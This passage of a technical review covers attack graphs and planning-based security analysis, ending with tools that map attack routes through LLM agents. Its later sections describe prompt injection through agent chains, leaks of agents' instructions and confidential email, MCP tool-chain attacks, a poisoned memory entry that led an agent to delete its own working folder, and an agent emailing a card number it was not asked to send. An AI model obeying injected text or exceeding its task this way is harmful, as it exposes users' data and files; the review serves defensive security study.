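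The final run, in which the planner finds no plan, is the one that matters for safety. The planner, Metric-FF, starts with a fast search that follows the most promising action at each step and can miss a plan that exists. If that fails, it switches to a slower search that finds a plan whenever one exists, so only the failure of the slower search proves that there is no plan.

One of the published plans has 29 steps, and several of them are the administrator's ordinary work, such as logging in at a moment that suits the insider. The planner chooses everyone's actions, including those of people who have no wish to help. This makes some plans far-fetched, but it also makes a finding of "no plan" stronger, because the finding holds whatever the insider's colleagues do, as long as their actions are in the domain. Harp and colleagues suggest that an analyst can also add a made-up action to represent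 a flaw nobody has discovered yet, and see what an attacker could do with it.

*SPEAR* automates the repairs as well. It builds the PDDL files from a scan of the network, then searches through changes to the network, such as replacing an old version of a program. It accepts a set of changes if the attacker has no plan left and legitimate users can still reach the service they need. Nobody knows in advance how much trouble each change would cause, so the tool offers the administrator several alternatives to choose from. The administrator can also test other changes, in what security researchers call a *what-if analysis*. Unlike MulVAL's rules, the actions in the PDDL files can make facts false, so an attacker can lose access as well as gain it.

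On a test network of six servers, the tool found 21 sets of attack paths to the administrator's server. It suggested four pairs of changes, and any one pair would block all the paths. It can also make attacks longer where the administrator doesn't want to block them completely. In one example, the shortest attack grew from three steps to five.

These searches can take much longer than Harp and colleagues' five seconds because the tool reruns the planner for each change it considers. Finding two solutions for one target took between seven seconds and almost nine hours. The designers added a heuristic for choosing which changes to try first, but it slowed the search in nine of twelve comparisons on the six-server network. On randomly generated networks of 10 to 30 computers, it reduced the average time in every comparison, although the times varied enormously from one network to the next.

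The same group demonstrated a tool based on this work at the planning conference ICAPS in 2026. *i-EXAM* (Podder, Ganim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool draws the network, displays several attack plans and uses a language model to explain in ordinary English why a proposed change would block them. The group reports that the heuristic consistently cuts computing time by about half. That matches the earlier results for random networks of 30 computers but leaves out the slower results on the six-server network. They also say that the tool finds a plan exactly when an attack path exists. This is true of the graph the tool builds from its scans, which won't include any flaw the scanners miss. They have yet to test the tool with administrators or on larger company networks.

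In all of these examples, the planner can use only the actions in its domain file, and people can easily leave out actions that seem harmless. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a simulated chemical plant. The researchers first gave the planner the attacker's actions and the faults that could follow from them, and it found no way to rupture the reactor. When they added the plant's own safety procedures, such as raising an alarm or switching equipment into maintenance mode, the planner found a route. An attack caused a fault, the response to that fault exposed a computer that the attacker couldn't reach before, and a second attack through this computer led to the rupture. The researchers confirmed every step on a test system of virtual machines and a simulated plant. The first result was correct for the incomplete list of actions, so a certificate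 for it would have passed every check.

### Planning with missing information

Classical planning assumes that every action works and that the planner knows the whole starting state, but an AI agent usually sees much less. *AgentBoundary* (2026) models an agent with tools as a *partially observed* process. Each tool call may change the environment's state, but the agent receives only an observation, such as the text the tool returns. It has to choose its next action based on the user's instruction and what it has seen and done so far.

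Suppose the office assistant doesn't know whether the confidential file contains an address. A sensible plan would be to read the file, use the address if there is one and look one up if there isn't. This plan is a tree rather than a list of actions, with a branch for each thing the assistant might observe. If every action had two possible observations, a plan ten actions long could have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings.

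The planner also has to track every state the assistant might be in. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ states, and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states. The office assistant's four facts give 16 possible states and 65,536 sets. If the planner records how likely each state is as well, the number of possible beliefs is infinite. Planning with incomplete information therefore takes far more computation than classical planning, which is already hard.

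Analysts can avoid much of this work if they only want to know what the environment permits. An assistant, for example, can leak a file without knowing what is in it. So the analyst can give the planner complete knowledge of the environment and write each possible result of an action as a separate action, which lets the planner choose how every uncertain event turns out. If the planner still finds no plan, an agent with less knowledge and worse luck can't reach the unsafe outcome either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest treating a language model's output this way, as a choice that could go in any direction. The method produces false alarms, because some plans will depend on coincidences that almost never happen.

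Uncertainty is harder to avoid when people need to know whether a plan would work in practice. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic attack scenarios for a cyber defence exercise in Singapore, so their program carried out each step on virtual machines in a test network. If a step failed, the program had to look for another way. Each attempt took minutes, whereas a planner can consider a step in milliseconds, so the program could explore only a small part of the network's possible routes.

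### Combining planners with language models

Writing a domain file by hand is slow, and several groups now use language models to help. Wang, Li and colleagues used one to turn the manuals of security tools into a PDDL domain with more than 1,800 actions, over thirty times as many as Harp and colleagues had. *Contract2Tool* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and tries to learn the preconditions and effects of an agent's tools automatically. Language models often write PDDL that is grammatically correct but describes the wrong problem, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). A few missing actions are tolerable when someone only wants examples of attacks, but a single missing action may be enough to make the conclusion that no plan exists false.

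Using a language model is safer when another program can check its work. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a language model writes the planner's heuristic together with a proof that the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. An overestimate could make the planner miss the lowest-cost plan, but the proof-checking program Lean can catch such an error. The guarantee covers only tasks that meet certain conditions. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, the robot arm must hold no more than one block at the start.

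A language model can also act on the plan. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025), a planner tracks which steps depend on which during authorised security tests, and a language-model agent attempts the steps. If the agent fails at a step, that result applies only to that agent on that attempt, and a more capable agent could still follow the route.

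## Why does the number of states explode, and what do the remedies cost?

Each new true-or-false fact doubles the number of conceivable states, so a description with *k* facts has 2ᵏ of them. Computer scientists call this growth the *state explosion*. The office assistant's four facts gave 16 conceivable states, of which seven could occur. Suppose the office gives the assistant 20 more jobs, such as booking a meeting room or ordering paper, and we add a fact to the description for whether each job is done. None of the jobs involves the confidential file, but each of the seven states can now occur with any combination of the 20 jobs done. The number of reachable states rises to 7 × 2²⁰ = 7,340,032, and the number of transitions between them from 8 to nearly 82 million.

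The logical attack graph grows by only two nodes per job, one fact and one action, so it goes from 8 nodes to 48. *FASHION* (Callahan, Curry and colleagues, 2020) makes the same comparison for computer networks. If an attacker could gain *k* capabilities, a state graph needs 2ᵏ nodes, while a dependency graph needs *k* nodes for the capabilities and one for each exploit.

### How large a network the tools can handle

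Early attack-graph tools ran into state explosion even on small networks. A review from March 2005, which Ou and colleagues quote, found that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines. When Ou and colleagues ran Sheyner's model-checking tool on 10 machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

Their own tool, MulVAL, built logical attack graphs for simulated networks of 1,000 machines, all connected to one another. Sheyner's tool ran on a slower computer with a quarter of the memory, so the individual times are hard to compare. But this difference doesn't explain why the running time of Sheyner's tool grew exponentially as they added machines, because a slow computer lengthens small jobs as well as large ones.

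MulVAL's most computationally intensive rule is that an attacker who controls one machine can reach another if the network allows it. With 1,000 machines, there are about a million pairs to check, and one more machine adds about 2,000 pairs instead of doubling the work. In the tests, the running time grew somewhat faster than the square of the number of machines because looking up facts took longer as the tables filled. The largest graphs used nearly all of the computer's one gigabyte of memory.

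A compact graph can still contain an enormous number of separate paths. An earlier version of MulVAL printed the paths one by one, and their number exploded on a real network of only 20 machines. Exact probabilities also become impractical to calculate somewhere between 100 and 1,000 nodes, especially if the graph has many connections, according to *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016). The paper's approximate method handled artificial graphs with thousands of nodes. Its running time was proportional to the number of nodes, and its error was typically below 0.03.

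Callahan and colleagues also had to approximate, because they wanted to compare many possible configurations of a network. They used two measures. The first finds the attacker's most likely path but checks only one prerequisite of each step, so on the office assistant's graph it would count "look up the address, then send" as a path, although the assistant also needs a draft. The second covers everything the attacker could reach. They combined the two and could usually produce a configuration within 30 minutes for data centres of up to 613 devices.

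*Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) covers the largest networks. The researchers ran their tool, NetSPA, on three real networks of 200 to 3,400 computers, and each analysis took a few minutes. Scanning programs had reported flaws on hundreds of these computers. With NetSPA, administrators usually had to examine fewer than ten by hand, those an intruder would need as stepping stones. The administrators found incorrect firewall rules, servers that needed repair and some false alarms from the scanners.

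Twenty years later, Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, returned to full state graphs with much more powerful hardware. The main results look like this:

| Tool and type of graph | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheyner's tool, state graph | 10 machines, five flaws each | 10 million edges; about 15 minutes |
| Early MulVAL, separate paths | 20 machines (real) | number of paths exploded |
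| MulVAL, logical graph | 1,000 connected machines (simulated) | completed with 1 GB of memory |
| NetSPA, reduced graph | 200 to 3,400 machines (real) | a few minutes |
| NetSPA, reduced graph | 40,017 machines behind a firewall (simulated) | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| NetSPA, reduced graph | 128,000 machines, no firewall (simulated) | 65 minutes |
| Li and Hale, state graph | 150 machines, 30 with a flaw (simulated) | 5.9 million states, 56.6 million edges; 137 seconds |

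The number of machines is a poor guide to how long the analysis takes. NetSPA took longer on 40,017 machines than on 128,000, largely because an intruder could take over about half of the machines in the smaller network but only 5% in the larger one. In another test, with 10,000 machines, Lippmann and colleagues raised the share that an intruder could take over from 1% to 100%, and the time rose from just over a minute to nearly 23 minutes.

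### Assuming that nothing is ever lost

Logical attack graphs stay small mainly because of monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses an ability or privilege. Paul Ammann and colleagues introduced it to attack graphs in 2002. A program that makes this assumption can keep one growing list of facts instead of tracking combinations of them. On each pass, it adds whatever the available actions can make true, and it stops when a pass adds nothing new.

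For the office assistant with 20 extra jobs, the first pass adds 22 facts: the assistant has read the file, it knows the address, and it has done each of the 20 jobs. The second pass adds the draft, and the third adds the sent text. The fourth adds nothing, so the program stops. It has answered the question without visiting any of the 7.3 million states individually.

Monotonicity can produce false alarms. Suppose the assistant starts with permission to send email outside the company, and the office withdraws that permission as soon as the assistant opens the confidential file:

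| Action | Precondition | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | none | file read | may send outside |
| Look up | none | address known | |
| Draft | file read | draft written | |
| Send | draft written, address known, may send outside | text sent | |

The assistant must read the file to write the draft, and once it has read the file, it can't send anything outside, so the full model has no route. A program that assumes monotonicity keeps "may send outside" on its list after the assistant has read the file, so it reports that the assistant can read, look up, draft and send. An operator who trusted this result would wrongly conclude that the safeguard was useless.

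Muñoz-González and colleagues accept that monotonicity doesn't always apply but consider it reasonable in most cases. Ou and colleagues argue that the root cause of nearly all network attacks is a misconfiguration, which is the same whether or not the attacker loses some access along the way. That is a good argument for an administrator who wants to find configuration mistakes. It's less helpful to the operator of an AI agent, who may need to check whether withdrawing a permission at the right moment works as a safeguard.

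The opposite answer, "no route", is more reliable. Suppose a possible sequence of actions in the full model leads to state *s*, and the same actions lead to state *s*⁺ in the monotonic model, where nothing is ever lost. Both models start with the same facts and each action adds the same facts to both, but only the full model removes any. So *s*⁺ contains every fact in *s*, and the agent can take any action in *s*⁺ that it could take in *s*. If *s* is unsafe, so is *s*⁺. Every route in the full model therefore also exists in the monotonic model, and if the monotonic model has no route, neither does the full one.

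This proof works only if the preconditions and the unsafe outcome require facts to be true, never false. Suppose a filter blocks outgoing mail, and the assistant can switch the filter off. If sending mail requires "filter on" to be false, a program that never makes facts false will wrongly report that the assistant can't send any. The analyst can fix this by adding a separate fact, "filter off", which becomes true when the assistant switches the filter off. An unsafe outcome that involves a loss also has to be stated as a fact that becomes true. "The backup exists" can never become false in a monotonic model, so the analyst has to describe the danger as "the backup has been deleted".

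NetSPA had a similar gap. Its graphs correctly represented attacks that only disable a service or make a firewall stricter, because these can't open a new path. They didn't include some attacks that make a firewall more permissive, such as adding a rule that lets in traffic from a blocked address. Lippmann and colleagues also mention attacks that use stolen passwords for machines the intruder can't yet reach from the machine that stored them. A "no route" result from NetSPA therefore didn't rule out these attacks.

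Planning models that drop monotonicity, such as the one Podder describes in *AI Planning in Cybersecurity*, can show that withdrawing a permission blocks a route, but their search is no longer guaranteed to stay small.

### Merging routes that differ only in order

The office assistant's three original routes contain the same four actions in different orders. If we add 20 jobs and the assistant does them all before it sends the text, it can arrange the other 23 actions in 23!/2 ways, or about 1.3 × 10²², because the only rule is that reading comes before drafting.

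*Partial-order reduction* avoids much of this work. If two actions don't affect each other, the program tries them in one order and skips the other. The program has to establish that the actions are independent, and the reduced graph omits some states the agent might pass through. This makes the graph less useful to an operator who wants to follow a running agent, since the agent may take its actions in an order the program skipped.

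The method also can't help when the assistant's choices lead to different results. If the assistant has to approve or reject each of 20 invoices and can't change its mind, there are 2²⁰ possible final results, whatever order it handles them in. Ou and colleagues say that graphs can remain exponentially large after a program has removed the duplicate paths, and that nobody had shown that partial-order reduction made a significant difference for attack graphs. Phillips and Swiler had used something similar in 1998 but published no measurements.

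NetSPA uses a simpler rule that works well on networks. A graph of every order in which an intruder can take over machines has more than three million nodes for 10 machines, and an eleventh machine makes it about ten times larger. Lippmann and colleagues therefore assume that intruders exploit each flaw as soon as they can. If an intruder could have used a flaw earlier on a path, the program doesn't add it later on that path. In an example with four target machines, this leaves seven nodes besides the intruder's own machine, whereas the full graph has 24 complete orders.

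The reduced graph still gives correct answers when an administrator deletes any combination of flaws from it, as long as each attack has the same effect whenever it happens. It is therefore called a *predictive* graph. An even smaller graph shows just one path to each machine. It is quick to build but can't show whether repairing a flaw would help, because the intruder may have another path that the graph omits.

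### Describing many states with one formula

Two rules describe the 7.3 million states of the busy office. A draft exists only if the assistant has read the file, and the text has gone out only if there is a draft and the assistant knows the address. These rules allow seven combinations of the four original facts and don't restrict the other 20. A program that works with such rules can handle all the states at once. This method is called *symbolic* model checking, and NuSMV uses it.

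NuSMV stores each set of states as a *binary decision diagram*, a chart that tests facts in a fixed order and merges identical parts. The size of the diagram can depend heavily on that order. Suppose each of 20 folders has a sharing setting on the main server and another on a backup server, and the two must always match. If the diagram tests each folder's two settings together, it has 62 nodes. If it tests all 20 settings on the main server before any on the backup, it needs a separate path for every combination of those 20 settings and has more than three million nodes.

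Finding a good order is difficult, and some sets of states have no small diagram in any order. The diagram itself then explodes in size. An analyst using symbolic methods therefore often can't know before running the program whether it will finish.

### Searching only a limited number of steps

A program can also save time by ignoring routes longer than some limit. If the limit for the original office assistant is three actions, the search finds nothing. With a limit of four, it finds all three routes. When such a search finds no route, it has only ruled out routes within the limit.

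The result applies to routes of any length only if the limit is high enough. In a monotonic model with *k* facts, a limit of *k* actions is enough, because the agent can leave out any action that makes no new fact true. In general, the limit may have to be as high as 2ᵏ − 1, since the shortest route could pass through every state once. For example, in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, although 60 facts are enough to record which of the three pegs each disc is on.

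An AI office assistant probably wouldn't need a million actions to leak a file, so limiting the length of the routes searched may be a sensible way to find the most likely accidents. But the analyst needs some other argument to rule out longer routes.

### Leaving out detail

*Abstraction* means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one. For example, an analyst could treat 50 outside addresses as one, or delete the facts about the 20 extra jobs. Whether this is safe depends on what the simpler description leaves out.

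NetSPA uses a cautious abstraction of software flaws, assuming that any intruder who can reach a flaw can use it. Lippmann and colleagues made this assumption because they couldn't obtain reliable details of what each exploit required. The model leaves out the intruder's skill, tools and motivation. This may add routes that few intruders could follow, but it doesn't remove any. Lippmann and colleagues defend the assumption with a study of the flaws announced in the first half of 2004, which found that about 70% were easy to exploit.

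They also merged machines into groups, because firewalls can make even the reduced graph very large. Each machine that an intruder can attack through a firewall becomes the start of a separate copy of everything behind it. In one simulated network of about 1,000 machines with two firewalls, the graph had more than 18,000 nodes. Grouping machines that the intruder could take over from the same places and with the same privileges shrank the graph to five nodes and cut the time to build it from 37 seconds to less than a tenth of a second.

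The smaller graph still correctly shows which machines are at risk, but it doesn't show which member of a group gives the intruder access to the next one. An administrator can therefore use it to judge the effect of repairing a whole group, but not of repairing one machine within it.

Deleting facts is more dangerous. Leaving out the 20 extra jobs is harmless only if they have nothing to do with the leak. Suppose one of them is booking a meeting, and the assistant can attach its draft to the invitation. The text could then leave the company without the "send" action, and an analyst who had deleted the booking as irrelevant would miss this route. A program can find irrelevant facts by working backwards from the unsafe outcome through the preconditions, but it will keep the booking only if the description already includes the fact that invitations can carry attachments.

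### Using more computers

Running the search on parallel hardware is the only remedy that leaves the model unchanged. Li and Hale divided the search between computers in a university cluster. Each computer explored its share of the states, and one then combined the results and removed duplicates. With two computers and 40 processor threads on each, exploring took 66 seconds and combining took 69. The finished graph needed 13.5 gigabytes of storage.

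Adding a third and a fourth computer made the whole job slower, because the exploration took about as long as before and the extra computers had more data to send to the one that combined the results. Li and Hale suggest leaving the graph in pieces or combining it in stages. Even if these changes work perfectly, adding hardware does little to offset exponential growth. Ten more unrelated facts would multiply the number of states by 1,024, so the analyst would need a cluster about a thousand times larger to add them, and the graph would take up nearly 14 terabytes even before counting the additional edges.

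### How hard the problem is in general

In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists, in the kind of planning that STRIPS does, is *PSPACE-complete*, so a cleverer program is unlikely to avoid these drawbacks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. These include all the problems in NP, such as the hitting set problem that arises when an analyst looks for the fewest actions to remove from an attack graph.

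The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions or two effects, so keeping every action simple doesn't make the problem easy. Other restrictions do help:

| What the actions may do | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Make facts true or false | PSPACE-complete |
| Only make facts true, but require some facts to be false | NP-complete |
| Only make facts true, and only require facts to be true | solvable in polynomial time |

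The last row is the monotonic model from the proof above. The middle row shows why the ban on requiring facts to be false matters for speed as well as correctness. If the assistant can send a report only when it has not yet archived it, archiving the report permanently rules out sending it. The program then has to consider which options to keep open, and the number of combinations can explode again even though no fact is ever lost. Even in the easiest case, where it is easy to decide whether a plan exists, finding the shortest plan is still NP-hard.

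Bylander's results are about the worst case. They mean that nobody should expect one program to be fast on every environment an analyst might describe, but an operator can't use them to tell whether a particular environment will be difficult. For example, a planner can instantly discard the office assistant's 20 extra jobs because they are unrelated to the goal.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

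Arguments about hardness have often also relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which AI systems disproved in October 2026. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem whose input is a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that for some constant *c* > 0, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

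OpenAI's model found a method for which the exponent is proportional to

*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*).

This still grows almost as fast as *n*, but its ratio to *n* shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*. OpenAI published the proof with a version for the proof checker Lean. An internal Claude model found another such method, which Anthropic published with a Lean proof in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

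Bylander's results don't depend on the hypothesis, and neither does Jha and colleagues' proof that finding the smallest set of actions to remove is NP-complete, because both compare the difficulty of one problem with that of others. Whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, known as the P versus NP question, remains open.

The refutation does affect arguments that assume the hypothesis to establish a minimum running time. Fortnow's examples include the search for a clique, a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. The hypothesis implied that this search requires exponential time. Anyone who has used the same reasoning to claim that a planning or attack-graph problem must take exponential time now needs a different argument. The claim may still be correct, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow notes in his post on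 Computational Complexity.

A faster method for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically speed up other problems. To use it for planning, a program has to translate the planning task into 3-SAT, with a variable for every fact at every moment and another for every action at every step. For the busy office, with 24 facts, 24 actions and a limit of 24 steps, the translation needs nearly 1,200 variables. The office has fewer than 17 million conceivable states, so visiting them all could easily be quicker than running a method whose exponent grows almost as fast as the number of variables. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Translating it into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the new method brings no improvement.

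The practical effect is smaller still. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far too many for any computer's memory. Programs that solve such logic problems today use conflict-driven clause learning, in which they find why a partial choice of values failed and avoid repeating the mistake. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat this technique.

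## What have attack graphs of AI agents shown so far?

Most attack graphs of AI agents are still small. *ATAG* presents one of the first, which covers a travel-planning system with three agents and has only 18 nodes. Researchers have therefore had little trouble with state explosion, but deciding which nodes to connect is harder.

In a computer network, an intruder can use a flaw if it exists and the intruder can reach it. The nodes in an agent's attack graph are language models, tools, memories and data sources, and some of the edges depend on how a model responds to text. Suppose a stranger sends the office assistant an email telling it to forward the confidential file. This is a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants in the hope that a model will treat it as an order. The assistant may ignore this message but obey a reworded version, and nobody can predict its response by reading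 its code.

An analyst could draw an edge wherever an attacker's text can reach the model, but this will produce false alarms. The analyst could instead draw edges only where somebody has seen the model obey such text, but this leaves out any attack nobody has tried. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume the worst. They propose a graph that labels each edge with the attacker's technique and its precondition, and marks where a defence could cut the path.

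Connections between tools are also hard to find. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. An analyst can find connections in an ordinary program's code by looking at which functions call each other, but an agent's tools don't call each other. One tool may write a file that another later runs, but the model or the user chooses that order while the agent is working, so even the complete code of both tools contains no link between them.

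### ATAG: rules for known attacks

In June 2025, the ATAG team extended MulVAL, the tool that applies if-then rules to facts about a network. They added facts about which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the answer, what tools each has, and how the agents pass information to one another. They also added facts about which language model each agent runs on, what weaknesses that model has, and which protective checks are missing.

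There was no standard catalogue of language models' weaknesses, so the team started one. It had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists an attack, the model version it works on, and details such as the kinds of tools involved, the likely harm and, if known, the attack's success rate. One attack on a small Llama 3 model, for example, succeeded 64% of the time.

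The team tried ATAG on two applications. In the trip planner, the first agent works out where and when the user wants to travel, the second researches the destination on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. The attacker wants to send the traveller to a dangerous place. ATAG applies three rules, each of which requires four facts about the system:

| No. | Conclusion | Because … |
|---|---|---|
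| 1 | the first agent is open to prompt injection | it receives the user's request; it runs on a certain model; that model has a recorded weakness; nothing filters the agent's input |
| 2 | the second agent acts outside its task | 1; the first agent passes its output to it; it runs on a certain model; that model has a recorded weakness; it can use the internet |
| 3 | the third agent misinforms the traveller | 2; the second agent passes its output to it; it runs on a certain model; that model has a recorded weakness; its answer goes to the user |

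The other application answers email. An orchestrator agent hands out work to four others, which fetch messages, sort them into categories, rank them by urgency and write replies. The routes in ATAG's graph lead to two unsafe outcomes. A reply can reveal the agents' own instructions to the attacker, or it can reveal the contents of confidential emails.

The rule for the second leak requires the first to have happened. This matches the team's demonstration, in which the attacker learned how the system worked before going after the emails. If an operator stopped the first leak, the route to the emails would disappear from the graph, even though an attacker who guessed the system's design might still succeed. Sheyner's rule that an intruder must scan a network first had the same weakness.

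The team devised both attacks, wrote rules for them by hand, and then ran ATAG on the same two applications, so it's unsurprising that the graphs contained the attacks. The case studies show that MulVAL can represent an attack that spreads from one agent to another, but they don't test whether ATAG can find an attack its designers hadn't thought of. The team left tests on larger systems for later.

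Two features of the rules also make an empty graph hard to trust. If the operator adds an input filter, the first conclusion in the table no longer follows and the whole route disappears, even though Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey found that such filters help but aren't yet reliable. The rules also require a recorded weakness, so if the operator moved all three travel agents to a new model, the graph would be empty until somebody attacked that model and added the result to the database.

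ATAG also gives each agent a risk score, which is the number of its connections to other agents multiplied by the attack's success rate. With five connections and a 64% success rate, the score is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, which is useful for ranking agents but isn't a probability. For a whole route, ATAG multiplies the risks of the steps. The product is the route's chance of success only if each step's chance is estimated given that the earlier steps succeeded. In both applications every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so an attack that works on one agent may well work on the next, and multiplying separate success rates could make a route look safer than it is.

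### Candidate routes and confirmed routes

A *candidate route* is one that a system's description allows. It becomes a *confirmed route* when somebody carries it out on the system, usually on an isolated copy, and observes the unsafe outcome. Zha and colleagues add a level in between, the "reported finding". Their program turns a candidate into a reported finding by proposing a test and predicting its effect, and an analyst confirms the finding by reproducing that effect.

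A confirmed route proves that this version of the system is unsafe in the tested set-up. A route may still be possible after a failed test, because the agent may have refused on that occasion or the test machine may have lacked something the route needs. For example, some of Zha and colleagues' reports remained unconfirmed because a login or storage service was unavailable.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, test every candidate route that remains after their program has removed duplicates. AgentLens works in five steps:

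1. It reads the agent's code and configuration files and draws a graph of the components, with edges for calls, data flows and control flows.
2. It marks components that may have weaknesses, using public vulnerability databases and an AI search of the agent's own code.
3. It marks the guardrails, such as permission checks and requests for human approval.
4. It lists paths from the places where outside text can enter to dangerous operations, such as running commands or changing files. If several paths share the same start, end and weaknesses, it keeps only one.
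5. A language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns for each path. AgentLens runs the conversation on the agent, with the agent's defences switched on, and checks whether the violation occurs. Security experts then review the result.

Lv and colleagues tried it on five popular open-source agents that write software:

| Agent | Components with possible weaknesses | Paths tested | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Minutes |
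|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 | 35 |
| Average | 107 | 14 | 8.8 | 40 |

In total, AgentLens confirmed 44 vulnerabilities from 70 paths, a ratio of 62.86%. The share of paths that worked could differ slightly, because one path might reveal two vulnerabilities or two paths might reveal the same one. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

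One confirmed route in Aider passes through two functions that handle web addresses. Neither checks whether an address leads to an internal machine that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. Aider asks the user to approve the request, but this step doesn't check the destination either. The graph shows that the same address passes through both functions in turn, which a list of separate weaknesses would not show.

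Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with two earlier tools. AgentFuzz runs the agent but tests it with one prompt at a time, while Agent Audit examines the code without running it. The table gives the number of confirmed vulnerabilities in Aider and in Langflow, a program for building agents.

| | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

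In Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 chains of function calls that ended in potentially dangerous operations. It generated 30 test messages for the relevant chains, but none of the messages reached such an operation. Each of the earlier tools found no vulnerabilities in one of the two programs, although both programs had some, so a single tool finding none is weak evidence that a program is safe.

AgentLens's own results vary from run to run too. Lv and colleagues tested Aider five times with the same graph but new test conversations each time. They confirmed eight vulnerabilities in one run and seven in each of the other four, so a single run can miss a vulnerability.

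### Harmful combinations of ordinary tools

Zha and colleagues used their program, SCAN-MCP, to examine 10,121 MCP servers, which are programs that make tools available to agents, with 90,200 tools in total. For every ordered pair of tools on a server (992 pairs if the server has 32 tools), SCAN-MCP uses a language model to judge whether the first could produce something the second uses or meet one of the second's preconditions. It then lists chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a potentially harmful operation.

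It reported 27,123 possible vulnerabilities, of which 8,422 involved more than one tool. Nobody has tested most of these. In a sample of 100 servers, Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of the 20 multi-tool reports, though all 19 came from nine servers. They also ran the last tool in each confirmed chain by itself, from the same starting state, and it never caused the harm, so the danger came from the combination of tools, as with the office assistant.

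*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) describes an earlier search for tools that could take in an attacker's text, collect private data or send that data out. The researchers ran the tools and confirmed that they could perform these individual steps, but an agent must still combine the steps for the attack to work.

SCAN-MCP covers complete chains, but only within one server. An agent can use several servers at once, so it could read a file through one and send it through another, and this route would appear in neither server's graph. The limit of four tools probably leaves out some longer routes as well, since about 26% of the multi-tool reports involved four tools, compared with 34% that involved three and 41% that involved two.

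### Agent-BOM: what an agent has and what it did

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a graph for investigating what an agent has already done. The graph, called Agent-BOM after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's parts, has two layers. The *static layer* contains what exists before the agent starts a task, such as its model, standing instructions, tools and long-term memory. The *runtime layer* contains what appears during the task, such as the user's request and the agent's goal, reasoning, decisions and actions.

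For the office assistant, the static layer would include the mail tool, and the runtime layer would include the decision to send a particular draft. An edge between them would show that the decision led the assistant to use the tool. An investigator starts at a suspicious point in the graph, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks details such as whether the source was trustworthy.

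Li and colleagues reproduced four attacks on OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. In one, the agent saved a harmful instruction in its long-term memory, retrieved it in a later session and deleted its own working folder. A map of an agent's routes will miss this kind of route if it assumes that every session starts with an empty memory, so the state should include the memory's contents.

An operator can draw Agent-BOM's static layer before deployment, but the runtime layer records only what the agent has done. Operators can therefore use Agent-BOM to explain a route the agent took, but not to list the other routes it could take. Li and colleagues note that gaps in the logs cause gaps in the graph, and they don't guarantee complete detection. They also exclude the model's innocent mistakes.

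### Routes that need no attacker

ATAG, AgentLens, SCAN-MCP and Agent-BOM are mainly about attacks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey lists five kinds of adversary: outside attackers, people who control content the agent reads, attackers in the supply chain, insiders and compromised services. The list doesn't include the agent itself, but *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also counts an agent's faulty reasoning, poor decisions and misaligned values as threats.

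The routes a program finds depend on where its search starts. AgentLens starts from places where untrusted content can enter. A search like this could miss a route that involves no text from an attacker. For example, the office assistant might summarise a confidential file every Friday and one week send the summary to the wrong client.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, start with the agent's own conduct. In their example, a user asks an agent to email the payment date from a transaction record to an auditor. The agent sends the whole record, including the credit card number. Let *T* be the data from the record that the agent sends, *I* the data the user asked it to send, and *N* any other data that the task can't do without. The agent has exposed too much if

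*T* \ (*I* ∪ *N*)

is not empty. In the example, *T* contains the card number, while *I* and *N* do not.

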